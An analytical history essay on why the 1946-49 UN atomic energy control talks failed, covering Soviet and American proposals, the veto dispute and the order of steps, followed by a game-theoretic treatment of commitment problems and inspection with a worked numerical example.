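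On 28 October Stalin told Hugh Baillie, the president of the United Press news agency, that strict international control was necessary. Molotov did not go as far in his speech the next day. He ended it with a four-point proposal for a general reduction of armaments, with a ban on atomic energy for military purposes as the first objective. This was a concession, since a general reduction would in principle have included the Soviet armies that worried the Americans. But the four points did not mention control, and Molotov left their implementation to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. He also warned that if one side used atomic bombs, the other might answer with "atomic bombs and something else".

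On 7 November Molotov told Stalin that American critics were attacking the Soviet plan for omitting international control (Molotov, 1946, *Cable No. 198*). He suggested adding a fifth point to set up permanent international control within the system of the Security Council, with special inspection bodies to check that countries reduced their armaments and kept the atomic ban. He reminded Stalin that earlier Soviet disarmament proposals had provided for permanent control commissions with inspectorates. He added that if the United Nations adopted the point, the Soviet Union would have to produce something more specific.

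Two days later Stalin, writing from Sochi as "Druzhkov", agreed in Stalin (1946), *Incoming Cable No. 2030*, but asked for one change. He wanted control of the atomic ban kept separate from control of other armaments, because the first should continue indefinitely and the second should not. Once it was confirmed that countries had reduced their armies, he wrote, further control was "not to our advantage". One English version uses "constant" for control of the atomic ban. Another, Stalin (1946), *Telegram of the President of the Council of Ministers of the USSR*, has "permanent", which fits the contrast with a control that ends. The difference matters because "constant" control could mean inspectors who never leave a plant, which the Soviet Union would refuse in 1947.

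Stalin was thus more willing to accept lasting inspection of atomic weapons, which he lacked, than of conventional forces, in which he led. The Americans had the opposite preference. Stalin also preferred to add the American proposal on inspection to the Soviet text instead of putting forward a Soviet one, so that the whole could pass as a joint Russian-American proposal. He left the decision to Molotov.

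Molotov drafted the fifth point with two commissions, one for armaments and one for the atomic ban. In Molotov (1946), *Cable Nos. 423-424*, dated 25 November, he later proposed cutting the words that showed the armaments commission would be temporary, because he thought they would make the Soviet position easier to criticise. He added that the delegation could raise the matter later in the Security Council. Stalin replied on 27 November that he agreed.

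With this text the Soviet Union accepted standing international inspection of atomic energy, which Gromyko had dismissed in July. But the text still left the commissions' powers undefined and placed the commissions under the Security Council. It also kept the same order of steps, because it did not require inspectors to be at work before countries destroyed their bombs.

### The control proposals of 11 June 1947

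The Soviet Union specified the powers seven months later. Gromyko presented the new proposals as an addition to his draft treaty of 1946, which still stood. They provided for an International Control Commission with its own inspectors and the same membership as the existing UN commission. The inspectors could enter any enterprise that mined, produced or stored atomic materials. They could weigh and analyse what they found, examine the records, and demand explanations from governments. They would visit periodically and could make special inspections if they suspected a violation of the ban.

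*Time* magazine described the Soviet plan as "cut from old cloth". This was unfair to its section on inspection, which was more detailed than anything the Soviet Union had offered before, but fair about the order of steps. Governments would conclude a special convention on the rights and duties of the Control Commission "in accordance with" the convention banning atomic weapons. A year later, in the Security Council, Gromyko was still demanding that the ban come "in the first place".

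The proposals did depart from the American order in one respect, by applying controls "simultaneously" to all enterprises, from the mines to the plants that generated atomic energy. Inspectors would have entered Oak Ridge and Hanford as soon as they entered the Soviet mines, rather than after a survey of raw materials. This would have removed the stage at which the Soviet Union was most exposed, without requiring any bombs to be destroyed first. The Soviet Union could have offered this change separately, as an amendment to Baruch's stages, but it offered it together with the ban.

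The Soviet proposals let governments go on owning and running their plants, an arrangement that Lilienthal's board had thought impossible to police. The Soviet Union opposed stationing inspectors permanently in any country and, as Wu reports, would agree only to inspections of declared plants at definite intervals. A government that knew when the inspectors were coming could have moved material between visits. American officials concluded that the Soviet plan was "concerned chiefly with bookkeeping and reports".

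Hidden plants were a harder problem, and the commission's majority complained that the Soviet proposals "virtually ignored" them. That complaint leaves out the special inspections, which inspectors could in principle have used to follow up a suspicion. But the Soviet text gave them access to atomic enterprises without any right to search the country for undeclared ones. The majority's own report of September 1947 contained 21 proposals on aerial and ground inspections and surveys, six of which dealt with secret activity. The difference was important to the American case for controls first, because a country that wanted to break out of the treaty would have been very unlikely to use a declared plant.

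The Control Commission could make recommendations to governments and recommend measures against a violator to the Security Council, where the veto applied, but it could not punish anyone itself. The Soviet proposals allowed governments unrestricted research for peaceful purposes, and gave the Commission its own laboratories so that its staff could keep up.

### Two conventions at once, 1948

The Soviet Union changed its order of steps in the autumn of 1948, at the General Assembly in Paris, but not in its first proposal there. That proposal, made on 25 September, called for a ban on atomic weapons, a control body within the framework of the Security Council, and a one-third cut within a year in the land, naval and air forces of the five permanent members. An equal percentage cut would have preserved the Soviet Union's proportional lead on land. The proposal set no timetable for the ban or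 the control body.

At the start of October Andrei Vyshinsky, the Soviet deputy foreign minister, proposed that the UN commission draft two conventions, one to prohibit atomic weapons and one to establish international control, and that governments sign both and bring them into force at the same time. For more than two years the Soviet Union had insisted that the ban come first. Under the new proposal, if the talks on control failed, there would be no ban either, and the United States would keep its bombs. This addressed the American fear that the Soviet Union would take the ban and then never agree to controls.

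The offer to bring both treaties into force on the same day did not address the fear of being cheated during the first months, because the two could take very different lengths of time to carry out. If the 1946 timetable still applied, the United States would have had three months to destroy its bombs. In that time the Control Commission would have had to hire inspectors, agree on its rules and make its first visits to plants across the Soviet Union. In practice the offer could still have bound the leader first, with the last American bomb gone before the inspectors could report on anything.

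Soviet instructions also put the ban first. In November 1948 Moscow drafted a directive telling its delegation how to handle a proposal for national quotas on atomic production. According to the Wilson Center, the Soviets held that quotas would be useless without a prohibition of atomic weapons, and the British and Americans disagreed.

Vyshinsky's offer did not specify what the second convention would contain, and the Soviet Union did not change its position on this. The United Nations (1949) recorded that the Soviet side was still relying on its proposals of 11 June 1947 when the permanent members of the UN commission consulted again in 1949. A critic in the Assembly that year said the latest Soviet text asked all nations to sign one of the conventions, "or perhaps both", with no effective means of enforcing the prohibition.

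## How the talks broke down, and how far the order of steps was to blame

In public, the two delegations in 1946 argued more about the veto than about the order of steps. Baruch wanted any country that broke the atomic treaty to face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto.

### Punishment without a veto

In July 1946 the American delegation gave the commission a list of violations that would count as serious threats to peace. The list included possessing or using a bomb illegally, separating bomb material, seizing one of the Authority's plants, and running a dangerous project without a licence. The Security Council would vote on how to respond, and no member could veto the decision.

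The penalties were Baruch's own idea. Wu records that Conant had warned Lilienthal's board at the outset to leave sanctions to the Security Council. The board expected a serious violation to lead to war, but did not discuss how governments would organise that war. When Baruch raised penalties at a meeting with the board and Acheson's committee, both groups unanimously opposed them, apparently because they thought them unworkable in the politics of the time. Baruch's delegation replied that without penalties the plan was only a warning device. Lilienthal agreed, but he and Acheson argued that absolute security was unattainable. Baruch later consulted the Joint Chiefs of Staff. General Dwight Eisenhower and Admiral Chester Nimitz doubted that sanctions would be effective or acceptable, while General Carl Spaatz of the air forces supported them. Truman approved both the penalties and the ban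 on the veto.

Baruch's main reason was speed. He believed the plan would give other countries three months to a year of warning, and that a Security Council debate could use up that time. "The bomb does not wait upon debate", he told the commission. Soviet diplomats had also used the veto often in the first months of the United Nations, and American officials expected any violation to come from the Soviet Union or an ally. Wu also suggests a personal motive. Baruch had wanted to negotiate the abolition of all weapons, but Byrnes told him this would be a serious mistake, so he may have turned to strict penalties as a substitute.

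His critics thought the ban on the veto was worth very little. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann pointed out that if control broke down, so would cooperation in the United Nations. Wallace argued in September 1946 that once a treaty was in force, a violation would leave the other signatories free to do whatever they thought necessary, including declaring war.

Suppose the Soviet Union had seized a plant on its own soil. A veto would have let it block a resolution against itself, but whether or not the resolution passed, the United States and its allies would have had to decide whether to fight, and with the same armies. A resolution would have given them some legal authority and perhaps the support of a few hesitant governments. The American delegation almost conceded this in July, when it cited Article 51 of the UN Charter, which lets states defend themselves against armed attack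 without waiting for a vote. It suggested that the atomic treaty could define "armed attack" to include some of the preparations for one.

The ban on vetoes would have hurt the Soviet Union much more than it helped the United States. Most members of the United Nations leaned towards the Americans, and Skobeltsyn, the Soviet scientific adviser, expected any control organisation to be American in practice. Under the American order of steps, the United States would also have kept its bombs through the early stages. A friendly majority could then have authorised punishment of the Soviet Union while only the United States could carry out an atomic attack. Zaidi and Dafoe read Baruch's idea of punishment as including such an attack. So the order of steps made the veto more valuable to the Soviet Union, even though the delegations argued about the two issues separately.

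Baruch was also asking for something his own government had refused a year earlier. American negotiators had insisted on the veto in the UN Charter because the administration would not let others send American forces into action without its consent. Senators seemed to welcome Baruch's plan when he briefed them in June 1946. But in 1948 the Senate Foreign Relations Committee wrote that all the great powers, including the United States, would vigorously oppose giving up the veto over enforcement.

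### The vote of 30 December 1946

In July Gromyko told the commission that the Soviet Union could not accept the American proposals "either as a whole or in their separate parts". The committee handling the political questions then suspended its work until the scientists had reported. By the end of October Baruch wanted a vote. *Memorandum by Mr. John G. Ross*, written by an adviser to the American delegation at the General Assembly, reports that Baruch had asked Truman for permission to hold one before 15 November and expected to win it by ten to two.

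Molotov's speech to the Assembly on 29 October complicated this plan by tying atomic energy to general disarmament. Ross then met Acheson and other officials in Washington, and they agreed that Baruch should have his vote. They wanted the vote to "sharpen" the question of whether the Soviet government was set against international control with adequate safeguards. They also wanted a resolution that would not force other governments to vote openly for the United States or against the Soviet Union. They were planning how to make a Soviet refusal plain to the world, and the memorandum contains no proposal to change the American terms.

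On 13 November the commission decided to report to the Security Council by the end of the year, and on 5 December Baruch submitted his proposals for the report. Nine days later the Assembly passed a resolution on disarmament, much of it in wording Molotov had suggested. The resolution did not mention punishment or the veto. Gromyko asked for time to study Baruch's text, and Baruch gave him three days.

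This pressure annoyed several governments that distrusted the Soviet Union. *Time* reported that Britain, Canada and the Netherlands had expressed displeasure at American inflexibility, and that only Australia and Brazil still supported an immediate vote. The magazine also criticised Baruch's talk of punishment, arguing that a government willing to commit a major violation would probably be willing to refuse punishment too. Baruch gave way and accepted a Canadian amendment that sent his text to a working committee to align its wording with the Assembly's resolution. The amendment passed ten to none. Poland abstained, and Gromyko said he was not taking part in the discussion.

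The commission met for the final vote on Monday 30 December. Gromyko spoke first, in English instead of his usual Russian. The Australian Delegation reported home that evening that he had three main objections:

- The report did not place the control system specifically within the Security Council system.
- Its proposals on the veto amounted to revising the UN Charter.
- The first step should be a decision to prohibit atomic weapons.

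He asked the commission to set the draft aside and go through Baruch's proposals of 5 December item by item. The Australians answered that this would throw away six months of work. The Dutch delegate suggested a separate vote on the veto clauses, to show how much the members agreed on, but did not press the idea. Ten members voted for the report at 3.27 in the afternoon, according to Kihss (1946) in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, written for the *New York Herald Tribune*. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The commission had taken 28 weeks and 82 meetings, by *Time*'s count.

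Later accounts sometimes get the day or the place of the vote wrong. OSTI dates it to 31 December, which was the deadline for forwarding the report. Zaidi and Dafoe place it in the Security Council, but it took place in the commission, where no member had a veto. The Soviet Union could abstain there without letting the plan through, because it could still block it in the Council.

The order of steps was still in dispute on the day of the vote. The Soviet Union wanted a prohibition of the bomb to come first, while the report called for a prohibition inside a single treaty that would also set up controls. Kihss was too hopeful in thinking that the veto over punishments was the only major difference left, since he reported in the same story that Gromyko demanded a ban based on the Soviet draft of June. OSTI says the Soviet Union abstained because the plan failed to prohibit the bomb, but the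 report did call for a prohibition.

The dispute over the veto had meanwhile narrowed. Molotov had accepted in the autumn that no country should be able to veto the daily work of inspectors, and Gromyko repeated on 30 December that control bodies should decide by majority "in appropriate cases". An American negotiator could have asked him which cases those were. Bernhard Bechhoefer, whose history of the talks Wu draws on, saw this as a way to move the argument from the veto to the less sensitive question of what inspectors could do. Wu dates the opportunity to a Soviet amendment of 1947 and blames Baruch for insisting on his original proposal. But Baruch, who missed the earlier opportunity on 30 December, resigned with his staff soon after the December vote, so his successors share the blame for 1947.

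### Three reports and the meaning of "destruction"

After Baruch left, some of the Americans who had shaped the plan suggested withdrawing from the talks, but allied governments discouraged them. The Security Council debated the commission's first report without reaching agreement and returned the question to the commission in March 1947. The commission then considered 12 amendments that the Soviet Union had proposed to the report, one of which led to an argument over a single word.

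The commission had used "disposal" to mean taking bombs apart and putting their uranium or plutonium to peaceful use. The Soviet amendment called for the "destruction" of finished and unfinished weapons, and did not provide for the material inside them. Soviet delegates agreed that nobody should destroy this material, which was valuable as fuel. The American delegate replied that the material was the real danger, because a government that kept it could build new bombs. He said the commission should therefore be discussing how to control it. The Soviet delegate insisted that control could not be discussed apart from destruction. The delegates tried to settle the matter in a resolution but could not agree on what "destruction" meant.

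The argument over what it meant to destroy a bomb was hard to settle because each definition implied an order of steps. If destroying a bomb means taking it apart, a government can do it on the first day of a treaty, before any inspectors exist. If it means putting the plutonium out of a government's reach, someone else must already be able to receive and guard it. The Soviet Union could not accept the second definition without accepting that controls came first, while the first would have required the United States to agree to give up its weapons before anyone controlled the material in them.

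The second report, in September 1947, addressed some Soviet fears. The control agency would own dangerous plants and materials as a trustee for all the signatories. The treaty, not the agency, would set the principles for spreading plants and stockpiles among countries, so that no government could gain a military advantage by seizing those on its soil. Some searches would require a warrant or special consent. Ten members approved the report, Poland abstained, and this time the Soviet Union voted against it. The Security Council, busy with Palestine and the dispute between India and Pakistan, decided not to consider the report.

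None of this settled when the United States would give up its bombs. The majority held that it should do so once the safeguards in operation clearly provided security for every participating state. Like Baruch's offer, this condition had no date. In its third report, in May 1948, the commission repeated its 1946 paragraph on stages word for word. It said that more detail would serve no useful purpose until governments agreed on the basic principles of control.

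In April 1948 the commission rejected the Soviet control proposals of June 1947, resolving that they ignored existing technical knowledge and did not provide an adequate basis for control. In its third report, the commission declared an impasse and asked for its work to stop. When the UN Security Council took up the report in June, Gromyko accused the United States of burying the ban on atomic weapons under less important questions. The Soviet Union vetoed a resolution approving the commission's three reports.

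That autumn Vyshinsky offered two simultaneous conventions, and the Assembly responded by approving the majority's plan by 40 votes to 6, with 4 abstentions. His offer changed the order of steps but not the controls, which the majority had already judged too weak. Americans who believed Soviet-style inspections could never find a hidden plant had no reason to give up the bomb on the day inspections began. Wu thinks the vote was more useful as propaganda than as a step towards agreement. The Assembly insisted on further talks, but they quickly deteriorated, and in November 1949, after the American monopoly had ended, it agreed to suspend them.

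### Rival explanations

Historians disagree about whether the United States and the Soviet Union missed a real chance. In his *Foreign Affairs* essay *Sharing the Atom Bomb*, Chace (1996) suggests that the Cold War might not have happened if Acheson had succeeded. He blames the increasingly confrontational atmosphere for undoing Acheson's proposal. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure was overdetermined, meaning that it had several causes and removing one would probably not have saved the talks.

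The case for blaming the order of steps starts with Soviet objections. *Pravda*, the Communist Party newspaper, focused its first detailed attack on the Baruch Plan on the stages, asking why the United States could go on making bombs through most of the transition to international control. Bechhoefer considered the timing of the bombs' elimination "perhaps the most fundamental divergence" between the two sides. Zaidi and Dafoe add that any transition in stages favours one party at some point, and that the stages are especially hard to balance when the parties disagree about how strong each is.

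The veto is a weaker explanation, despite the attention it received. Besides objecting to punishment, Gromyko called international ownership of atomic plants "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable", and he would have had the same objection if Baruch had never mentioned the veto. Bechhoefer complained that Baruch gave the Soviet Union "the wrong reason" to oppose the plan. The Soviet Union could defend the rules of the United Nations in public and say less about the parts of the plan it feared more.

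Soviet secrecy was a much more serious obstacle. Drawing on the historian Gregg Herken, Zaidi and Dafoe report that Stalin was set against letting foreign missions into the country to inspect or monitor it. They think the Soviet Union would very likely have seen any inspections thorough enough to satisfy the United States as a threat to its existence. This problem would have arisen under any order of steps, since every workable plan needed inspectors at some point. But admitting them was more dangerous for the Soviet Union while the United States still had its bombs. Stalin accepted inspection bodies in November 1946, which suggests that his opposition was not absolute, although he never had to let an inspector in.

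Wu also discusses the hypothesis that the Soviet Union might have softened its position on inspectors if the United States had recognised Eastern Europe as a Soviet sphere of influence. She notes that nobody could prove or disprove this. If it is right, the missing concession was about Eastern Europe rather than atomic energy, and reordering the stages could not have supplied it.

American reluctance to give up the monopoly also mattered. Many officials believed that the bomb gave them diplomatic leverage and protected Europe from a Soviet invasion. They also thought they had plenty of time. Estimates of how long the Soviet Union would need to build a bomb ran from 5 to 25 years, and Groves likened Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile. Zaidi and Dafoe report Herken's argument that Baruch and his team were committed only to a deal that required no substantial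 compromise from the United States. According to Bechhoefer, the American army had shrunk so far by January 1947 that Soviet acceptance of the plan would have left the United States "naked". He suggests this may be why the United States never explained its stages in detail, but he does not accuse it of bad faith.

The sincerity of the American offer is harder to judge, because different people made it at different times. Zaidi and Dafoe think that the members of Lilienthal's board believed in their plan, but that by the middle of 1946 the administration had given up whatever hope it had and was negotiating for propaganda. The historian Shane Maddock goes further and calls Baruch's plan a propaganda ploy from the start. Supporters of international control could have examined the plan more closely. Barton Bernstein found that American scientists spent far more effort in 1946 on keeping domestic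 atomic energy under civilian control than on analysing the international proposals.

The last explanation is that Stalin was going to build a bomb whatever anyone offered him. Zaidi and Dafoe cite historians including Campbell Craig, Sergey Radchenko and David Holloway for the view that he was fully committed to it after August 1945. He seems not to have feared an arms race, and thought he could catch up or make up the difference with larger armies. In his essay for the Wilson Center, Holloway writes that Stalin and Molotov followed the UN talks closely, but that this does not mean they thought an agreement possible or desirable. They also wanted to deny the United States any political gain from its monopoly on the bomb, and offering a reasonable-sounding alternative to Baruch's plan served that purpose.

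Gromyko came to the same conclusion. Forty years later, he said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up building his own bomb, and that Stalin "well understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons". If he was right, both leaders were negotiating over an agreement that each expected the other to refuse. Gromyko had worked for Stalin and knew the talks better than almost anyone, but he was describing Stalin's intentions in hindsight, knowing that both countries had kept their bombs. Wu also points out that Soviet negotiators may not have known how far their own country's programme had advanced.

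### Obstacle or excuse

Both governments may have wanted a deal but been unable to agree on who should go first. Or at least one of them may have opposed the deal itself and used the order of steps as a respectable reason to refuse. The public speeches fit both accounts, so choosing between them requires other evidence.

The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about the final system as well as the order of steps. In the American version an international body would own the dangerous plants, while in the Soviet version governments would keep them and inspectors would visit. This is good evidence that the order was not the only obstacle, because two governments divided only by the order would have agreed on the permanent arrangement. As Wu puts it, without agreement on what the system would be, it was hard to design how to get there.

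Governments that wanted a deal would also have bargained over the order. The United States could have offered a date for ending bomb production, or a condition that would trigger it. The Soviet Union could have proposed destroying the bombs in stages as inspections began. But Baruch's plan and the commission's three reports set no date for the United States to stop production, and until 1948 the Soviet Union insisted that a ban come first. This suggests that neither side was interested in a deal, though it happened partly because the commission's majority wanted to settle the principles of control before the timetable, which postponed the question that worried the Soviet Union most.

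The Soviet offer of 1948 to bring the ban and the controls into force together is the closest thing to a test of whether the order of steps was the main obstacle. If it had been, the offer should have revived the talks, and it did not. But the offer left the controls the Soviets had proposed unchanged, and it came during the Berlin blockade, when the two governments trusted each other far less than in 1946. Its failure shows that simultaneous dates were not enough by themselves in 1948, but Truman might have answered the same offer differently two years earlier.

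Both countries kept working on bombs during the talks, but this is weaker evidence of bad faith than people often claim. A government that wanted an agreement but expected the talks to fail would have done the same as one determined to have the bomb. To tell the two apart, we would need to know whether either leader ever worked out terms on which he would stop.

The private papers made public so far suggest that the talks failed more because the two sides were unwilling to make a deal than because of the order of steps. In cables from late 1946, Stalin and Molotov discuss how to make the Soviet position harder to criticise. They don't discuss what the United States would have to do for the Soviet Union to end its bomb programme. The American officials in Ross's memorandum were thinking about how to win a vote, and Truman had told Baruch not to throw away "our gun".

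The order of steps probably did not decide the outcome. With a better order, the talks would most likely still have failed over ownership and inspection, or because Stalin wanted a bomb and Truman wanted to keep his. Zaidi and Dafoe's list of changes that might have led to success supports this. It includes a Soviet Union content with junior status, fewer conflicts in Europe and Asia, and leaders much more worried about a long arms race, none of which involves a different order of steps. The list also includes equal strength in both conventional and atomic forces, which would have made a balanced exchange easier to find. The two sides quarrelled over who should go first partly because they had such different things to give up.

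The order of steps may have been more than an excuse. Either government, even if it sincerely wanted control, would have had good reason to refuse the order the other proposed. Each side's rejection of the other's plan therefore does not show whether it would have accepted a fairer one. Nor does the vote of December 1946, because it was on the whole package.

The evidence is thinnest on the Soviet side. Wu wrote in 1972, when outsiders could only infer Soviet reasoning, and Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledge that they rely mostly on work about the United States. Oppenheimer wrote in *Foreign Affairs* in 1948 that understanding the failure depended first on insight into Soviet policy, which he did not try to provide. The Stalin and Molotov cables help, but most date from the last three months of 1946, after both governments had committed themselves in public. The preceding winter and spring, between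 the Moscow meeting and Gromyko's speech of 19 June, matter more. A Soviet paper from those months that set out terms for stopping the bomb programme would be strong evidence that a different order of steps could have mattered.

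## Why the side that moves first is exposed

Even if both governments had sincerely wanted a deal in 1946, they could have failed to make one. Whichever gave up its advantage first would have had to rely on the other to do its part later, and no court or police force could have enforced that. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, in which both sides would prefer the deal to no deal, but one would gain by breaking it once the other had done its part.

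### Promises that nobody can enforce

In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), the economist Thomas Schelling described a kidnapper who would like to release his prisoner. The prisoner would gladly promise not to inform on him, but would have no reason to keep that promise once free, so the kidnapper does not let him go. Schelling also gave a simple game in which both players do better if they cooperate than if they refuse. He concluded that "whoever goes first, the other has an incentive to cheat". Moving at the same time does not help, because each player then expects the other to cheat.

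Schelling's remedy was to divide the bargain into small steps. If two people each agree to send a million dollars to the Red Cross on condition that the other does, whoever is due to pay second might keep his money. If they pay in many small instalments, each can test the other's good faith while risking only one instalment at a time. Schelling also thought that adversaries should practise on minor matters first. He warned that East and West might not be able to open talks at all if they had nothing left to negotiate except the final disposition of all territories and armaments, a situation close to the one in which the UN commission started in 1946.

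The political scientist James Fearon showed in his 1995 article *Rationalist Explanations for War* that such failures can happen even without suspicion. In his model, each state knows exactly what the other wants, and both would like to avoid the costs of war. But a state whose power is about to grow cannot bind itself not to demand more later. Its declining rival may therefore choose to fight now, even if it expects no attack, because it fears the peace it would have to accept once it was weaker.

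The same problem arises when the concession itself shifts power. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have wanted for the defence of Leningrad. According to Fearon, one of the main reasons was that the Finns did not trust Stalin to stop there, and a war followed that both sides had wanted to avoid. Giving up the American bombs or revealing the location of Soviet uranium would have been a concession of this kind, because it would have weakened the government that made it in every later negotiation. Powell (2006) traced Fearon's cases to one mechanism, a large and rapid shift in power. If he is right, the size of each step matters as well as the order.

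### A worked example

In this illustration, which uses invented numbers, two countries each have an advantage to give up. A country loses c = 10 by giving up its advantage, and the other gains b = 12, because each country fears its rival's advantage more than the rival values it. When both have given up everything, they have a working system of control, which is worth S = 3 to each. Completing the deal is therefore worth 12 − 10 + 3 = 5 to each country, so both want it. If either country stops partway, the other stops too. Both keep the benefits they have received so far, but there is no system of control.

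In a single exchange, the first mover gives up its advantage and loses 10, while the second mover gains 12. If the second mover then performs, it loses 10 and gets a system worth 3, so it is better off by 7 if it stops. The first mover can work this out in advance and stays out, leaving both countries with nothing instead of 5 each. Because the numbers are the same for both, either country would refuse to go first.

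Now split the exchange into n equal rounds. In each round the first mover gives up one slice and the second mover replies with one. A slice costs its giver c/n and is worth b/n to the other side. If the second mover replies in round k, it can look forward to n − k more rounds, each with a net gain of (b − c)/n, and to the finished system. So it continues if

c/n ≤ (n − k)(b − c)/n + S

The last round is the hardest because no later rounds remain, and a side that completes it gains only the system itself. The deal holds if that side loses no more by giving up the last slice than the system is worth to it (S).

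| Number of rounds | Cost of the last slice | Value of the finished system | What the second mover does in the last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 3 | Stops |
| 2 | 5 | 3 | Stops |
| 3 | 3.33 | 3 | Stops |
| 4 | 2.5 | 3 | Continues |

With four rounds, both countries complete the deal. The first mover never has more than one unanswered slice, so it can lose at most 2.5.

A deal with three rounds never starts. The first mover can see that the second will stop in round three, so it gives nothing in that round. Round two then becomes the last one, with no system to follow it, so the second mover would stop there as well. The same reasoning applies to round one.

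This is also why small steps are not enough by themselves. If S were zero, the last slice would never be worth carrying out, however thin it was. Neither would the slice before it, and so on back to the first. Schelling's instalments need something at the end that both sides want. In his account this is often the prospect of further dealings, which a cheat would lose, and S can represent that too.

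The order and size of the steps therefore matter only when S is between 0 and 10. If the finished system is worth 10 or more to each side, a single exchange works and either side can safely go first. If it is worth nothing to the side that replies, no schedule works. In between, the deal needs at least 10/S rounds. Some historians think Stalin would have built a bomb whatever anyone offered him. That would imply that S was close to zero for him and that a better schedule would not have saved the talks. The commitment problem explains the failure only if both governments valued a working system, but less than what they would have had to give up in a single step.

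### Concessions that come in one piece

Dividing an exchange into four equal rounds does not help a country that cannot divide its concession into four. Suppose the second mover would lose 6 by giving up one indivisible item, and 4 in total by giving up smaller items spread over the other three rounds. If the large item comes last, the second mover would have to lose 6 to gain a system worth 3, so it stops and the deal unravels.

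The same item can work if it comes early. In the first round the second mover still has slices worth 9 and the system worth 3 to receive, and 4 left to give up, for a future gain of 8, so it will give up 6. In the second round its future gain is 6.3, which is still enough. By the third round it is 4.7, and the second mover stops. A country should therefore not leave its largest concession until the end, when it has already received most of what it wanted. Fearon reached a related result for territory. The problem does not lead to war if two states can divide and trade land finely enough to adjust the odds of victory smoothly. It can lead to war only if the smallest possible transfer makes the odds jump.

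The American monopoly was hard to give up gradually. The United States could have taken its nine or so bombs apart one at a time, but until the last one was gone it would still have been the only country that had any. Because the American plan left dismantling the bombs until last, the United States would by then have had little left to gain except the finished system, and that is the point at which the second mover stops. American officials may have fully intended to keep their promise, but a Soviet planner could not count on it, because keeping the promise might by then no longer have been in the American interest.

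Soviet secrecy was the other indivisible item, and the American plan put it near the beginning. Survey teams could have worked region by region, but much of what the Soviet Union wanted to hide was at a few important sites. Suppose the first mover loses 6 by making its first concession, and the second mover responds with four equal concessions, losing 2.5 on each. After the first mover's opening concession, the second mover has received most of what it will get. If it makes its own first concession, it can expect to gain only 0.3 from the rest of the deal, including the system, so it keeps its 2.5 and stops. The American plan thus put a large Soviet concession at the start and a large American one at the end, and in this example either is enough to wreck the deal.

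The sequence the Soviet Union proposed had the same fault in reverse, since the United States would make its large concession at the start and the Soviet Union would make its own at the end.

Swapping the two large items in the first round does not solve the problem either, because whoever goes second in that round would have to give up 6 with only 3.8 still to come. A less even schedule can work. One side gives its large item first but holds back smaller concessions until the other side has given its own large item. The first side gives up 3 by making those concessions, and the other side gains 3.6 from them. The other side, which has already made its small concessions, then gives up 6 to get 3.6 and a system worth 3, a gain of 0.6. The first side finally gives up 3 for a system worth 3, which is only just worthwhile. With margins this thin, a small misjudgment of S by either side would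 make the deal fail. The American plan left the Soviet Union little to hold back in this way.

### Restraint that becomes more expensive

So far, a country has lost the same amount with each slice it gives up. If what it is giving up becomes more valuable while the deal is under way, it loses more with each later slice. Suppose the loss grows by 50% a round, so that the four slices are worth 2.5, 3.75, 5.6 and 8.4. The second mover will not give up a slice worth 8.4 for a system worth 3, so the deal again unravels from the last round.

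Adding rounds no longer helps. The loss from the last slice is 7.5 with two or three rounds, 8.4 with four and 10.1 with five, because each extra round gives the loss more time to grow. The four-round deal holds only if the loss grows by no more than about 6% a round.

Shorter rounds would help, because the important factor is how much more a side would give up by stopping at one step than at the step before. But each round has to last long enough for each side to check what the other has done, and in 1946 that meant sending people across a continent to look for mines. The Soviet Union would have given up much more by stopping in early 1949, a few months before its first test, than by stopping in 1946. This problem might be more severe for a fast-moving technology such as AI.

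### What inspectors learn

A schedule of small steps works only if each side can see whether the other has taken its step. Arms control is usually said to be rare because countries fear secret cheating. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, thought this explanation incomplete, because a country that wants to prove its honesty can let inspectors in. They asked why countries so often refuse to do so.

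In the model, one country might arm in secret and another monitors it. The first keeps the agreement if the risk of getting caught and losing the deal's benefits outweighs the advantage of arming. The monitoring therefore has to be good enough to deter cheating, which is called the transparency requirement. If inspectors learned only whether the country was arming, the two sides could always make a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat, because the inspected country could open up until cheating was no longer worthwhile.

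But inspectors also learn where the factories are, how well soldiers guard them and what the country lacks. The watching country can use this in a war or an arms race, and it cannot bind itself not to. The inspected country therefore needs a limit on what inspectors see, which is the security requirement. A deal is possible only if some level of access would satisfy the watching country and still be safe for the inspected one. Otherwise, Coe and Vaynman conclude, no deal will work, even if both countries would be better off with one.

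This adds a second commitment problem. The exposed party fears that the other will use what it has learned, whereas in the worked example it fears that the other will stop paying. Moving in small steps gives little protection against this, because a country that stops cooperating still knows what its inspectors saw.

Coe and Vaynman tested the idea on three sets of negotiations. Their strongest case is Iraq between 1990 and 2003. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the offices of the security service that protected him. That service was also responsible for hiding the weapons programmes, so inspectors investigating the programmes would have learned about Saddam's security as well. The United States was trying to overthrow him at the time, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection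 teams. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss the danger that inspections posed to the regime. The recordings are good evidence because the speakers had no foreign audience to persuade. Officials in Washington took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq had weapons to hide.

The second case comes from between the world wars, when the great powers limited their large warships by treaty without inspections, since spies could hardly miss a battleship under construction. They never agreed on limits for armies and air forces, which would have needed inspectors. Britain resisted inspection partly because its stocks of war material had run dangerously low. The First Lord of the Admiralty, the minister in charge of the navy, worried about showing the "bareness of the cupboard" to France, which was relying on a British guarantee against Germany. So a country may refuse inspectors to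 hide its weakness, even from a friend.

Coe and Vaynman's third case is the Cold War. The appendix to their article quotes a 1951 CIA estimate that more thorough inspection would leave less room for Soviet concealment but raise the risk of revealing American secrets. According to a 1963 American paper, the main Soviet worry about inspectors was that access to Soviet territory might yield more targets and make a strike on Soviet forces more effective. This is very close to the danger that the sequence the United States proposed in 1946 posed to Soviet mines and plants, but it is an American guess about Soviet motives, made 17 years later. The earliest Cold War document Coe and Vaynman cite is from 1951, so their evidence makes it more plausible that the Soviet Union refused inspectors in 1946 for fear of attack, but does not show that it did.

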